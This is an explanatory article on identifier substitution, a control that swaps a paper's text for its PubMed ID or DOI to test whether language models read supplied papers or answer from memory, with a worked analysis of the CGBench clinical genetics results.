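# Identifier substitution as a test of whether language models read scientific papers or remember them

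## Answering from memory and answering from a supplied paper

Identifier substitution is a control experiment for tests in which a language model answers a question about a scientific paper it has been given. A correct answer may come from the supplied text or from what the model learned in training, since the training text may well have included the paper or other people's accounts of it. To tell these apart, an experimenter replaces the paper's text in the prompt with only a code that names the paper (and, in a further run, with the code of an unrelated paper) and compares the scores.

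### What a model keeps from its training text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers inside the program) to improve the predictions. Much of that text comes from the web and includes journal abstracts and open-access articles. After training, the weights retain much of what those articles reported, although the model has no library of articles to look things up in.

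The knowledge a model can use without seeing any document is usually called parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's weights, which are its parameters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which reaches the model through the prompt. Supplied evidence is document text placed in the prompt for the model to use. "Remembering" is shorthand for drawing on parametric knowledge.

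When language models remember scientific papers, they rarely recite them word for word. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave medical models the first 50 tokens of texts from their own training data and checked whether the continuation contained 30 consecutive tokens of the original. Meditron-70B's did for 0.59% of PubMed abstracts and 0.41% of full-text articles. The rate for clinical guidelines was about 22%, though much of that recall may be boilerplate. When the researchers read 400 longer guideline matches from a smaller version of the model, 192 were copies of one website's disclaimer.

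The models may still have learned from the papers despite those low figures. Li and colleagues also show a continuation of an abstract about coronary stents that reproduces the finding almost word for word but fails the exact-match test. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) separates verbatim memorization, where the model reproduces the exact words, from factual memorization, where it can use the content in new settings. The paper notes that models very often pick up facts without ever being able to reproduce the documents.

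Their experiment suggests that even "having the fact" can be too strong a description. They generated documents about invented events, mixed them into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%, and trained models on the mixture. The models never trained on the questions, and the researchers had removed any that a strong model could answer without the documents. Accuracy on four-option questions about the events still rose, but it rose only slightly less on questions about events whose documents the researchers had held out of training. Some of the gain must have come from learning how these invented stories tend to go, and the researchers could not cleanly separate that from knowledge of particular facts.

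Something similar probably holds for papers. A model may have no record that a laboratory measured a particular enzyme, only an association between a gene's name and the word "pathogenic". That association can be enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

### Why a good score does not show reading

Each item in a document-grounded benchmark pairs a document with a question whose answer is supposed to follow from the document. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) has 6,211 questions on 494 open-access papers from eight fields. *ELAIPBench* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has 403 difficult multiple-choice questions, written by experts, about 137 papers on artificial intelligence. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) requires models to judge the evidence in clinical genetics papers as expert curators had.

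The score on such a benchmark doesn't show where the right answers came from. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measures directly how often models can answer without the documents. Its benchmark has 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents, and the question writers were told to avoid anything that could be answered from outside knowledge. Six frontier models, shown the questions without the documents, still got between 9.1% and 15.2% right, with an average of 11.2%. The researchers attribute about 3 points of the average to lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers and the other 8 to recall of public documents. The 8 may be a little high, because they counted every correct answer to the other questions as recall, and a model can sometimes guess a plausible value without having seen it.

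Models that are given the paper can also answer correctly without supporting their answers properly. Imran and Solanky ran eight models on 100 of their questions and asked for quotations to back up each answer. Factual accuracy was between 4.7 and 5.0 on a five-point scale, but only 70% to 85% of the quotations appeared in the paper. This is weak evidence about memory, since a model can read a passage and then misquote it, but it does show that correctness alone is little evidence of how a model used the text.

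### Four routes to a right answer

In an invented example, a benchmark item concerns a gene called ZKD7 and one of its variants, Arg212Ter. A variant is a change in the gene's DNA. The model gets a paper about the variant and has to say whether the paper supports the claim that the variant is harmful. The correct answer is yes, because cells with the variant had 4% of the normal enzyme activity in the paper's experiments.

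The model might read the paper, find the 4% figure in the supplied text and draw the conclusion from it. It might instead remember the paper because its training text included the abstract or a later review that mentioned the result. Or it might remember the label. Experts may have judged this paper for a public database and recorded "supports harm" beside its name, and if the training text included a copy of the database, the model can repeat that verdict without reasoning about the biology. Finally, it might guess from the question. "Ter" in a variant's name means that the change makes the cell stop building the protein too early, which is often damaging, so anyone who knows the notation can guess "yes" and is likely to be right.

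Guessing from the question also relies on the weights, because they store the model's knowledge of the notation. Unlike remembering the paper, it requires no knowledge of this particular paper. All four routes produce the same answer, "yes", and get the same score.

A model can also draw on memory while answering from a supplied text. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, with 12 questions each, and made versions with invented names, numbers and dates. The reasoning needed stayed the same. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models tested did worse on the invented versions, by as much as 15.7 points for one model on one type of question. Their wrong answers were rarely the real-world facts, as they often would have been if the models had simply been reciting. Familiarity with the topics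 seems instead to have helped the models work with the text in front of them.

### Contamination by the paper and contamination by the answer

Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or their source documents in a model's training data. Two kinds matter here. In contamination by the source paper, the training data included the paper or a close account of it, so the model may remember the paper. In contamination by the answer, the training data included the benchmark's label for the item.

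Earlier papers draw the same distinction under different names. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes "input" from "input-and-label" contamination, and *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) distinguishes "text" from "ground-truth" contamination. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, distinguish raw text from annotations. They consider exposure to the test set's annotations the most harmful case and say it completely invalidates the experiment.

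That ranking makes sense for most benchmarks. If the task is to mark the names in a Wikipedia article, having seen the article before gives a model only limited help. The gap is narrower in a document-grounded benchmark, because the answer follows from the paper, and a model that remembers the paper well enough has everything it needs. The score still means something different in each case, because a model that remembers the ZKD7 result has to work out that it supports harm, which is part of the task, while a model that remembers the verdict can skip the task entirely.

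Neither kind requires an exact copy. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) counts any leaked information that signals the correct label as contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that match a test question in substance but not in wording. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found. Their tests were code and logic puzzles, so the figures don't apply to scientific papers, but the mechanism plausibly does, since a review article that restates a finding is a similar kind of duplicate.

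Benchmark builders can try to prevent contamination. Dai and colleagues told their question writers to avoid highly cited papers, which lowers the risk by an unknown amount. *BioStudyBench* (2026) goes further and uses only papers that first became public after June 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models it covers. The researchers rejected 95 candidates because earlier preprints existed. They used a date cutoff rather than just instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge because earlier work had found that such instructions fail. Restricting papers by date is the cleaner solution, but it excludes the older literature, which contains most of the papers with careful expert judgments. A benchmark that relies on those judgments needs some way to check afterwards whether a model answered from memory.

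### When the source of the answer matters

For many purposes, it is fine for a model to answer from memory. Li and colleagues count accurate recall of clinical guidelines as a benefit of medical training. As long as the memory and the paper agree, the user gets the right answer either way. Answering from memory becomes a problem when they disagree, and a benchmark of old, well-known papers will contain few such cases.

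New documents are the obvious case in which answering from memory and answering from a supplied text can give different results. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 hepatitis B guidelines in 2024. The researchers wrote five patient cases for which the old and new guidelines recommended different treatment. Seven physicians judged that GPT-4's recommendations agreed with the new guidelines 91% of the time when it had access to them and 51% of the time when it answered from memory. Five cases is a small number, but the difference is in the expected direction. If the two guidelines had agreed on these cases, a model working from memory could have scored just as well.

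Corrections are harder, because the original has usually had years to spread. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. The models recognized between 12% and 18% of them as retracted, and the reasons they gave were often wrong. A model that does not connect a paper with its retraction will presumably keep repeating the finding, unless it uses a retraction notice in the prompt.

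A paper with a surprising result poses a milder form of the same problem, because the result conflicts with everything else the model has learned. Augenstein notes that models often ignore supplied context when it conflicts with what they learned in training. How often they do this seems to depend on details that should not matter. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) gave 31 models statements that contradicted known facts, such as the capitals of countries, and found that the phrasing of the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. Someone who uses a model to screen new papers wants it to report surprising results, and a high score on familiar papers is weak evidence that it will.

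### Identifiers

An identifier is a code that names a document or record. A PubMed ID, or PMID, is the whole number that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to each record in PubMed, its database of biomedical citations and abstracts. The digits contain no information about the paper's subject. A digital object identifier, or DOI, can be assigned to a paper or dataset in any field. It begins with "10." and a number for the organization that registered it, followed by a slash and a string that the organization chooses. In 10.2196/95565, 10.2196 stands for the publisher and 95565 identifies the article. Some publishers include an abbreviation of the journal's name after the slash, so a DOI can contain slightly more information about the paper than a PMID does.

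Both kinds of code appear throughout the scientific web, in reference lists and databases. ClinGen, the US-funded project whose expert judgments Queen and colleagues used, lists the PMIDs of the papers it has assessed. A model's training data could therefore have included the number next to the abstract or the experts' verdict. How much a model can recover from the number alone has to be tested separately.

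### Reading the scores

In a hypothetical set of ten papers like the one on ZKD7, six support a finding of harm and four do not. A model answers "yes" for five papers, four of them correctly, and "no" for the other five, three of them correctly.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 7 out of 10. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, here 4 out of 5. Recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the model found, here 4 out of 6. Precision and recall are also useful when an item can have several correct labels. Precision is then the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model gave.

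None of these numbers means much without the chance level, the score of a guesser who uses nothing specific to the item. For the same ten papers:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Always "yes" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Coin toss (average) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Always answering "yes" takes no knowledge and gets perfect recall. It is also more accurate than a coin flip, because "yes" is the more common answer. The chance level therefore depends on the metric and on how common each answer is. It also falls as the number of possible answers grows. For example, a random pick among 13 equally common labels is right about 8% of the time.

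In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. Because 146 of the trials had, a program that always answered "positive" would reach 58.4% accuracy. Given only a DOI, the models scored between 63% and 67%, which is 13 to 17 points better than a coin toss but only about 5 to 9 points better than always answering "positive".

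## The control and the comparisons it allows

A score from an identifier alone means little unless it is compared with the same model's scores on other versions of the prompt. Identifier substitution uses up to four versions.

### Four versions of one prompt

The full-text condition is the normal prompt, with the query and the paper's text. The query is everything in the prompt except the paper or its identifier: the question, the names in it, the instructions and any other data. In the true-identifier condition, the paper's own identifier takes the place of its text. In the random-identifier condition, the identifier of an unrelated paper goes there instead. The no-document condition, also known as closed-book, is the query alone. This is the ZKD7 item in all four forms:

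| Condition | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Full-text | Variant: ZKD7 Arg212Ter. Does the paper support the claim that this variant is harmful? Answer yes or no. Paper: We measured enzyme activity in cells with the variant. Activity was 4% of normal ... (and so on to the end of the paper) |
| True-identifier | Variant: ZKD7 Arg212Ter. Does the paper support the claim that this variant is harmful? Answer yes or no. Paper: PMID 90000417 |
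| Random-identifier | Variant: ZKD7 Arg212Ter. Does the paper support the claim that this variant is harmful? Answer yes or no. Paper: PMID 90002263 |
| No-document | Variant: ZKD7 Arg212Ter. Does the paper support the claim that this variant is harmful? Answer yes or no. |

Both numbers are invented. 90000417 stands for the ZKD7 paper and 90002263 for a paper about soil bacteria.

Replacing the full text with the true identifier removes the 4% figure and everything else the paper reports. The model still has the question, the variant's name and a number that points to the right paper. It can still remember the paper or the experts' verdict, or guess from the "Ter" in the variant's name. Replacing the true identifier with a random one changes only the digits, so the prompt keeps its layout and length, but the number no longer points to anything relevant. The no-document prompt omits the line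 with the number.

None of these changes removes the variant's name, so a model that learned about ZKD7 Arg212Ter in training may still recall the result from the name alone. The random identifier removes only one of the cues that could prompt that memory.

Some normal prompts already contain the identifier. Queen and colleagues, whose clinical genetics benchmark is the source of the paired true and random PMIDs, print the PMID above the abstract and the full text. With such a prompt, the experimenter can create the true-identifier condition just by deleting the text. If the normal prompt has no identifier, that condition both removes the evidence and adds a new cue.

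The model must also have no way to look up the PMID. A PMID leads to a PubMed record, so a model with a search tool could read the abstract. Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, ran a related set of controls on Claude Opus 5 and told the model not to use the network. They then repeated 150 items with every call logged and found that the model had retrieved nothing.

### Three differences

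Write F, T and R for a model's scores with the full text, the true identifier and the random identifier, and C for the chance level. A designer can compute three differences on the same items:

| Difference | What changes | Tempting reading |
|---|---|---|
| F − T | The paper's code replaces its text | What the model gains by reading the paper |
| T − R | An unrelated paper's code replaces the right one | What the model remembers about the paper |
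| R − C | A guesser with no knowledge of the item replaces the model | What the query gives away |

The three add up to the model's whole margin over chance:

F − C = (F − T) + (T − R) + (R − C)

Suppose that 60% of the correct answers in a test of 200 papers are "yes", so that a program that always answers "yes" scores 0.60. A model scores 0.85 with the papers, 0.70 with their PMIDs and 0.66 with random PMIDs. The differences between successive scores, down to 0.60, are 0.15, 0.04 and 0.06, which add up to 0.25. These differences do not necessarily mean that 15 of the model's 25 points above 0.60 come from reading, 4 from memory and 6 from clues in the question.

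The sum would be correct whatever the model did, so it is no evidence for that breakdown. The control also can't be used to distinguish between two models that could both get exactly these scores while treating the paper in opposite ways. One might work from the paper whenever it is provided and rely on memory only when the text is missing, while the other might repeat a remembered verdict whenever it has one and use the paper only when it doesn't.

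F − T can be negative. Brilli and Georgila computed a similar difference, subtracting accuracy with the names alone from accuracy with both the names and the evidence. Each of their 286 items paired a gene with a disease and asked whether a drug programme that had completed a Phase II trial went any further. The evidence was a dossier of genetic data. Claude Opus 5 got 78.3% right with the dossier and 83.6% without it, so if the difference measured what reading contributed, that contribution would be −5.3 points. Brilli and Georgila conclude that deleting evidence cannot by itself show whether a model uses the content, because deletion also changes the prompt's length and format. Dossiers with scrambled numbers or another item's data also lowered accuracy, but the genetic data barely predicted the outcome, so those comparisons can't show what caused the drop.

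### Choosing the random identifier

The random identifier should look like the true one but contain no information about the item. The designer still has several choices to make that affect the result. Queen and colleagues specify only that their random PMID was not the paper's own.

The code can be real or invented. A real one belongs to another paper, so it may have appeared in the model's training data, as the true one may have. But the model may remember that other paper and answer about it. An invented code avoids this, but the model may treat an unfamiliar code differently, for instance by declining to answer. Invented PMIDs also need checking, because most numbers in the range already in use belong to a record. A DOI with a made-up string after the slash is much less likely to match an existing one.

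A real code can come from another item in the benchmark or from outside it. Swapping codes among the items puts the same codes in both conditions, so a difference in scores can't come from one set of papers being older or better known. But experts have probably judged the swapped-in papers too. In the invented test with 60% "yes" answers, a model that remembered the verdict on every swapped-in paper and repeated it would be right about 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always answered "yes". R would fall below the score from the query alone, and T − R would come out too large. If the swapped-in paper concerns the same gene, the two verdicts are likely to agree, so T − R would probably come out too small. Codes from outside the benchmark avoid both problems, though the papers behind them may be older or more obscure.

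Matching the random code to the real one by year and publisher controls for some of the clues in an identifier. The National Library of Medicine assigns PMIDs roughly in the order in which records arrive, so the number roughly indicates the year. The first half of a DOI identifies the publisher. If the trials in that publisher's journals nearly always report success, a model could do well from this half alone, without remembering any particular trial. For 10.2196/95565, a matched random code would keep 10.2196 and take the rest from another article of the same year. T − R then excludes whatever the model infers from the publisher and the date. With an unmatched code, T − R includes those inferences, which is fine for measuring everything the code gives away but a problem if the claim is about remembering papers.

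For a benchmark built on expert verdicts, the safest substitute is probably a real identifier from outside the benchmark, matched to the original on year and publisher. Testing each item with several such identifiers would limit the effect of any single one.

### The older baseline: the question without the document

Before anyone used identifiers to test for memory, researchers did so by asking questions without supplying the document. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) used this method in *LongBench*, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with a reference answer. On questions about language-processing papers, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 43.3 with the paper and 12.4 without it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, it scored 51.6 with the documents and 31.7 without them. The researchers attributed the high score without documents to the presence of Wikipedia in training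 data. They called the difference between the two scores the delta score and suggested it as an indicator of how well a model understands long texts.

The delta score can also be small because a model makes poor use of the documents, so removing them hardly lowers its score. Llama2-7B scored 25.4 on HotpotQA with the documents and 25.5 without them. Its context window held about 4,000 tokens, while the documents averaged more than 9,000 words, so the researchers had to cut out the middle.

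Tests on famous novels show memory more clearly. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,305 questions about 89 English novels. GPT-4 picked the right one of four options 71.8% of the time with the novel and 60.9% without it. Guessing would give 25%. When it had to write the answer itself, it was right 46.9% of the time with the novel and 34.3% without. These drops of 11 to 13 points may understate how much the novels could help, because many were too long for GPT-4 and the researchers cut off the ends.

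For *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) told their question writers to avoid questions that could be answered from memory. GPT-4o got 50.1% of the 503 four-option questions right with the documents and 33.1% without. Four other models scored between 25.8% and 30.0% without documents, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's gap was smaller on questions about a single document, where it got 48.6% right with the document and 40.0% without.

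Some benchmark builders now use the no-document condition to filter out questions. For *RECON*, Arya (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,604 questions about 24 invented case files on crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. Three models tried every question without the file, under instructions to rely on prior knowledge and abstain if unsure. Arya removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly, leaving 1,414.

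The program had made up those case files, so no model could have remembered them. The models must have relied on the wording, the options and general knowledge, plus some luck, though luck probably explains only a small part. If three models guessed blindly on the 392 questions with six options and one right answer, two or more of them would be right on about 29. The no-document score therefore mostly reflects memory when the document is a famous novel, and how easy the questions are to guess when it is an invented case file. Readers can't tell which from the score alone.

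*MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) uses the no-document condition as the lowest of three levels of evidence. Sun and Peng asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the magnetic order of 18 materials, meaning the direction of the magnetic moments and how the pattern repeats. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.548 from memory, 0.676 with the abstracts from one literature search, and 0.839 as a full agent that searched repeatedly and read papers. The model's settings, the form of the answer and the scoring rules stayed the same. Part of the gain comes from the scoring method, since 15% of the score depends on citations, which a model without a search tool cannot check. But correctness alone also rose, from 0.536 to 0.743 to 0.874.

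The step from one search to the full agent is harder to interpret, because the agent ran more searches, used more databases and read full texts. Sun and Peng say they cannot separate the effects of these three differences. They also repeated the experiment with three newer models. The full agent had the highest average with each model, but with two of them its lead over answering from memory was within the margin of uncertainty. With those two, answering from memory also did better on average than answering from a single search. A benchmark's drop can evidently shrink with a newer model even when the questions stay the same.

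In the no-document baseline, the model may not be able to tell which scientific paper a question is about. Several papers may report on the same variant and reach different results, so a model asked "Does the paper support the claim?" could remember the right paper well and not know to use it. The true identifier specifies the paper, and the random identifier provides a comparison with the same layout. However, the no-document baseline also works for documents without identifiers, and it doesn't require the model to connect a number with a paper.

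It makes sense to run both. If R is well below the no-document score, the random code has probably misled the model, and T − R overstates how much the true code helps.

### From a drop to a conclusion

The natural conclusion is that a model had been reading if its score falls sharply after a PMID replaces the paper, and answering from memory if its score hardly changes. Together, these conclusions need five premises.

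1. The identifier recalls what the model memorised. If a model knows a paper but does not connect it with its PMID, an opaque identifier whose digits say nothing about the paper, T stays low and the drop looks like reading. Asking the model outright has a similar weakness. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 papers and what effect size each had found. It reported recalling 14, and none of the effect sizes it gave for them was within 0.20 of the published one. Perhaps it knew little about those papers, or perhaps the question failed to bring the knowledge out.

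2. The random-identifier score captures what the query gives away. Names in the query can bring back a great deal, including memories of the paper itself, and R then counts those memories as clues in the question. Brilli and Georgila tested Claude Opus 5 on 147 questions that supplied little more than a name and a list of candidate genes. Its accuracy was 74.2% with the name and 8.2%, about the chance level, with a meaningless token in its place.

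3. Replacing the text removes only the evidence. In practice it also makes the prompt thousands of tokens shorter and leaves the instructions referring to a paper that isn't there. A model may respond to those changes by guessing more, or by refusing to answer.

4. The model's behaviour without the text shows its behaviour with the text. Sun and Peng's results give some reason for doubt. Answering from memory, their model left out the propagation vector, which describes how a magnetic pattern repeats through the crystal, in 32% of the orders it reported. With abstracts in the prompt, it left the vector out in 85%. It seems to have stopped offering details from memory once it had documents to work from. Counterfactual text, meaning a document edited so that it supports a different answer, tests this premise more directly.

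5. The experimenter has measured the drop precisely and against the right baseline. With 18 materials, the gain of 0.128 that Sun and Peng found from a single search has a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.255, so the true gain could be close to nothing or about twice as large. The baseline can matter as much as the sample: in the invented test of 200 papers, taking a coin toss as the chance level would raise R − C from 0.06 to 0.16.

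## The CGBench experiment, with PubMed IDs in place of clinical genetics papers

Queen and colleagues released CGBench, their clinical genetics benchmark, in October 2025 and reported the PMID control in an appendix. They tested eight models with the papers in the prompt, then reran OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with PubMed IDs in place of the papers. Of these three, only o4-mini is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. All but two of the scores fit the researchers' explanation.

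### ClinGen and its evidence codes

ClinGen, the Clinical Genome Resource, organizes expert panels that judge whether genetic variants cause disease. *ClinGen API platform for classification of human genetic variants* (Shah, Farris and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2,800 people have contributed to ClinGen over a decade. By June 2025 its public Evidence Repository held 10,527 variants.

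A panel reaches its verdict in steps. It records a code for each type of evidence it finds, then combines the codes to put the variant into one of five classes, which run from "pathogenic" (disease-causing) to "benign" (harmless). The codes come from professional guidelines with 28 criteria, which *Quantitative thresholds for variant enrichment in 13,845 cases*, a paper on genetic hearing loss, summarizes. Each code has a direction and a strength, and both appear in its name:

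| Code | Primary level | Secondary level | Tertiary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP4 | P: the evidence points towards pathogenic | PP: its strength is "supporting" | PP4: the patient's symptoms or family history are highly specific to a disease with a single genetic cause |
| BS3 | B: the evidence points towards benign | BS: its strength is "strong" | BS3: well-established laboratory studies show no damage to the protein's function or to splicing (the editing of the gene's RNA copy) |

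CGBench scores each answer at all three levels. If the panel chose PP4, an answer of PP1 is right at the primary and secondary levels but wrong at the tertiary level, and an answer of BS3 is wrong at all three. The invented ZKD7 paper, which found 4% of normal enzyme activity, would be a candidate for PS3, the counterpart of BS3 for laboratory studies that show damage.

Panels can raise or lower a code's usual strength, marking the change with a suffix, as in PP4_Moderate. They also adapt the definitions to the diseases they cover, though usually not by much. For 62% of the codes, Queen and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the panels using the code had kept nearly the same wording.

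### The evidence-scoring task

The researchers ran the PMID control on evidence scoring, one of CGBench's three tasks. The model receives a variant, a disease, its inheritance pattern, a paper and the panel's full list of codes with their definitions. It has to name the code that the panel assigned based on that paper. A few items may have more than one correct code. The researchers collected 239 items and used 205 for evaluation. The 239 items cover 191 variants and 120 papers, so each paper appears in about two items on average.

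Each model answers every item five times. Precision@5 is the share of the five answers that are correct. Recall@5 is the share of the item's correct codes that appear at least once among the five answers. Suppose the correct code for ZKD7 is PS3, and a model answers PS3, PS3, PP3, PS3 and PM1. Its tertiary precision is 3/5, or 0.6, and its tertiary recall is 1. Its primary precision is 1, because every answer begins with P, as the correct code does. The published scores are averages over the items.

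To estimate chance performance, the researchers simulated a guesser that draws five different codes at random from each panel's list. Its tertiary precision is 0.038 and its tertiary recall is 0.180. Its primary recall is 0.980, higher than any model's, because five different codes nearly always include at least one P and one B. A confident model repeats the same code five times and so makes only one distinct guess. The simulated guesser is therefore a poor baseline for recall, and it is better to subtract the chance level from precision.

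The precision baseline also has a weakness. The prompt lists all the panel's codes, including those for evidence that experts take from databases instead of papers, but only 13 codes are ever correct in this task. The most common of these must therefore be correct for at least 16 of the 205 items. A program that always gave that code, with no knowledge of any variant or paper, would have a precision of at least 0.078, twice the published chance level.

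### Why the researchers expected little contamination

Queen and colleagues give three reasons to think the models had not simply memorized the answers. ClinGen's website shows a paper's PMID beside the panel's code, but not the paper's text. ClinGen keeps the definitions of the codes in a separate database. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, so no model could have seen them in training.

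For these reasons, a model is unlikely to have trained on anything resembling a complete test item. They are weaker evidence against a remembered label, because a model can repeat "PP4" without having seen that code next to the paper's text or the code's definition. The PMID could even help the model recall the label, since ClinGen prints the PMID, but not the paper's text, beside the code.

The site also gives context for the PMIDs. ClinGen's entry for c.441+5G>T, a variant of the gene PAH, has the code PP4_Moderate, two PMIDs and a summary of the evidence in one short passage. Variants of PAH can cause phenylketonuria, a disease in which the body cannot break down one of the amino acids in food. According to the summary, researchers had found the variant in more than 17 disease-associated copies of the gene and had excluded a deficiency of BH4, which can cause similar symptoms.

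A variant often has several codes, and the PMID may help a model choose between them. ClinGen's entry for another PAH variant lists PM3, PP4_Moderate, PM2 and PVS1, with a PMID beside PP4_Moderate alone. A model that had memorized the entry could recall all four codes from the variant's name and use the PMID to choose PP4_Moderate. The PMID alone would not be enough, because one paper can support different codes for different variants. PMID 17935162 is one of two listed beside PP4_Moderate in the entry for c.441+5G>T, but it also appears in the entry for a third PAH variant, where it supports PS3 because the enzyme kept 39% of its activity. A model therefore needs both the variant and the PMID to recall the right label, and the true-identifier prompt contains both.

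Copies of these labels exist elsewhere. According to the FDA, ClinGen also publishes its verdicts through ClinVar, a free public database. GeneBe, a website about variants, reproduces a panel's text, including the codes and PMIDs. Shah and colleagues estimate that AI web crawlers make about 2.4% of the requests to ClinGen's data services. The labels were easy to collect, though none of this proves that the training data of GPT-4o, Llama 4 or o4-mini included them.

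The papers were also easy to collect. Queen and colleagues could use only papers with full text freely available through PubMed Central, about 20% of the papers the panels had cited for variants. Free articles are the most likely to be in a model's training data. None of the three reasons concerns contamination by the source paper.

### The scores with the paper, its PMID and a random PMID

The researchers write of replacing the full text and do not mention the abstract, which the normal prompt also includes. They presumably removed both, since they describe the PMIDs as standing in place of the papers. These are the precision scores:

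| Level and model | Chance | Random PMID | True PMID | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, GPT-4o | 0.524 | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Primary, Llama 4 | 0.524 | 0.767 | 0.754 | 0.837 |
| Primary, o4-mini | 0.524 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.743 |
| Tertiary, GPT-4o | 0.038 | 0.055 | 0.152 | 0.383 |
| Tertiary, Llama 4 | 0.038 | 0.138 | 0.189 | 0.361 |
| Tertiary, o4-mini | 0.038 | 0.196 | 0.238 | 0.420 |

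At the tertiary level every model improves with each step from left to right. Subtracting each score from the next gives the size of the steps:

| Tertiary precision | R − C | T − R | F − T | F − C (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.017 | 0.097 | 0.231 | 0.345 |
| Llama 4 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.172 | 0.323 |
| o4-mini | 0.158 | 0.042 | 0.182 | 0.382 |

The text makes the largest difference for all three models. It accounts for 67% of GPT-4o's margin over chance, 53% of Llama 4's and 48% of o4-mini's.

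The models differ more in the smaller steps. GPT-4o scores barely above chance with a random PMID and gains 0.097 from the true one. o4-mini already scores 0.196 with a random PMID, and the true one adds 0.042, which could be noise, since each of the two scores has a standard error of about 0.025. If 0.078 replaces 0.038 as the chance level, R − C drops to 0.118 for o4-mini and to −0.023 for GPT-4o. The other two steps stay the same because they do not involve the chance level.

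GPT-4o's results look different when measured by recall. Its tertiary recall was 0.125 with a random PMID, 0.277 with the true PMID and 0.427 with the paper. The true PMID added 0.152 and the text a further 0.150, so recall alone would suggest that the PMID helped GPT-4o about as much as the text did.

The two metrics give different results because GPT-4o's answers varied more without the text. Dividing precision by recall gives a rough estimate of how consistent it was on items where it found the correct code at least once. By this estimate, about 4.5 of its five answers to such an item were correct with the paper, compared with about 2.7 with the PMID alone. Part of the gain in precision from the text therefore comes from more consistent answers.

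### What the researchers concluded

Queen and colleagues conclude that choosing a tertiary code requires understanding the paper, because scores at that level fall when a PubMed ID replaces the text. They note that the drop is less evident at the primary and secondary levels. They suggest this is because a model may have learned in training whether a variant is pathogenic, and may answer from that without using the evidence.

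For GPT-4o and Llama 4, the secondary level looks more like the tertiary level than the primary one. Removing the text lowered secondary precision by 0.156 for GPT-4o and 0.128 for Llama 4, but by only 0.065 for o4-mini.

Another experiment in the same appendix, run for a different purpose, supports the researchers' view of the tertiary codes. They had GPT-4o-mini summarize the papers and put the summaries in the prompt in place of the full text. GPT-4o's tertiary precision was 0.387 with the summaries and 0.383 with the papers, and Llama 4's was 0.364 and 0.361. The summaries were short but worked as well as the full papers and far better than the PMIDs, so a shorter prompt is unlikely to be the only reason the models scored lower with the PMIDs. This is not quite conclusive, since GPT-4o-mini may have added things it remembered to the summaries.

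With only the PMID in place of the paper, GPT-4o kept 40% of its full-text precision, Llama 4 kept 52% and o4-mini kept 57%. Some tertiary codes evidently don't require the paper, so "requires comprehension" is still too strong. The task was also hard with the full text, as even o4-mini gave the wrong code in 58% of its answers.

Queen and colleagues took full-text answers with the correct code and had a language model judge whether the explanation matched the panel's own. It found a match for 48.6% of GPT-4o's explanations, 53.4% of Llama 4's and 65.7% of o4-mini's. The true rates may well be lower, because the judge caught only 45% of the non-matching explanations in outputs that the researchers had reviewed by hand. So a model with the paper in its prompt often named the panel's code but cited different evidence for it, or drew a different conclusion from the same evidence. Some of those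 alternative explanations may be valid, as the researchers point out, but a correct code is weak evidence that the model understood the result that mattered.

### Why did o4-mini do worse with the paper?

o4-mini's primary precision was 0.876 with the PMID and 0.743 with the paper. Over 1,025 answers (five for each of 205 items), that is about 136 fewer answers with the correct direction with the paper than with the PMID. If the model's primary answers came from what it already knew about the variants, adding the paper should have made little difference. The researchers do not discuss the drop in precision.

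Recall fell less, from 0.912 to 0.859, which means that on many of the affected items o4-mini still gave the correct direction at least once, along with wrong answers.

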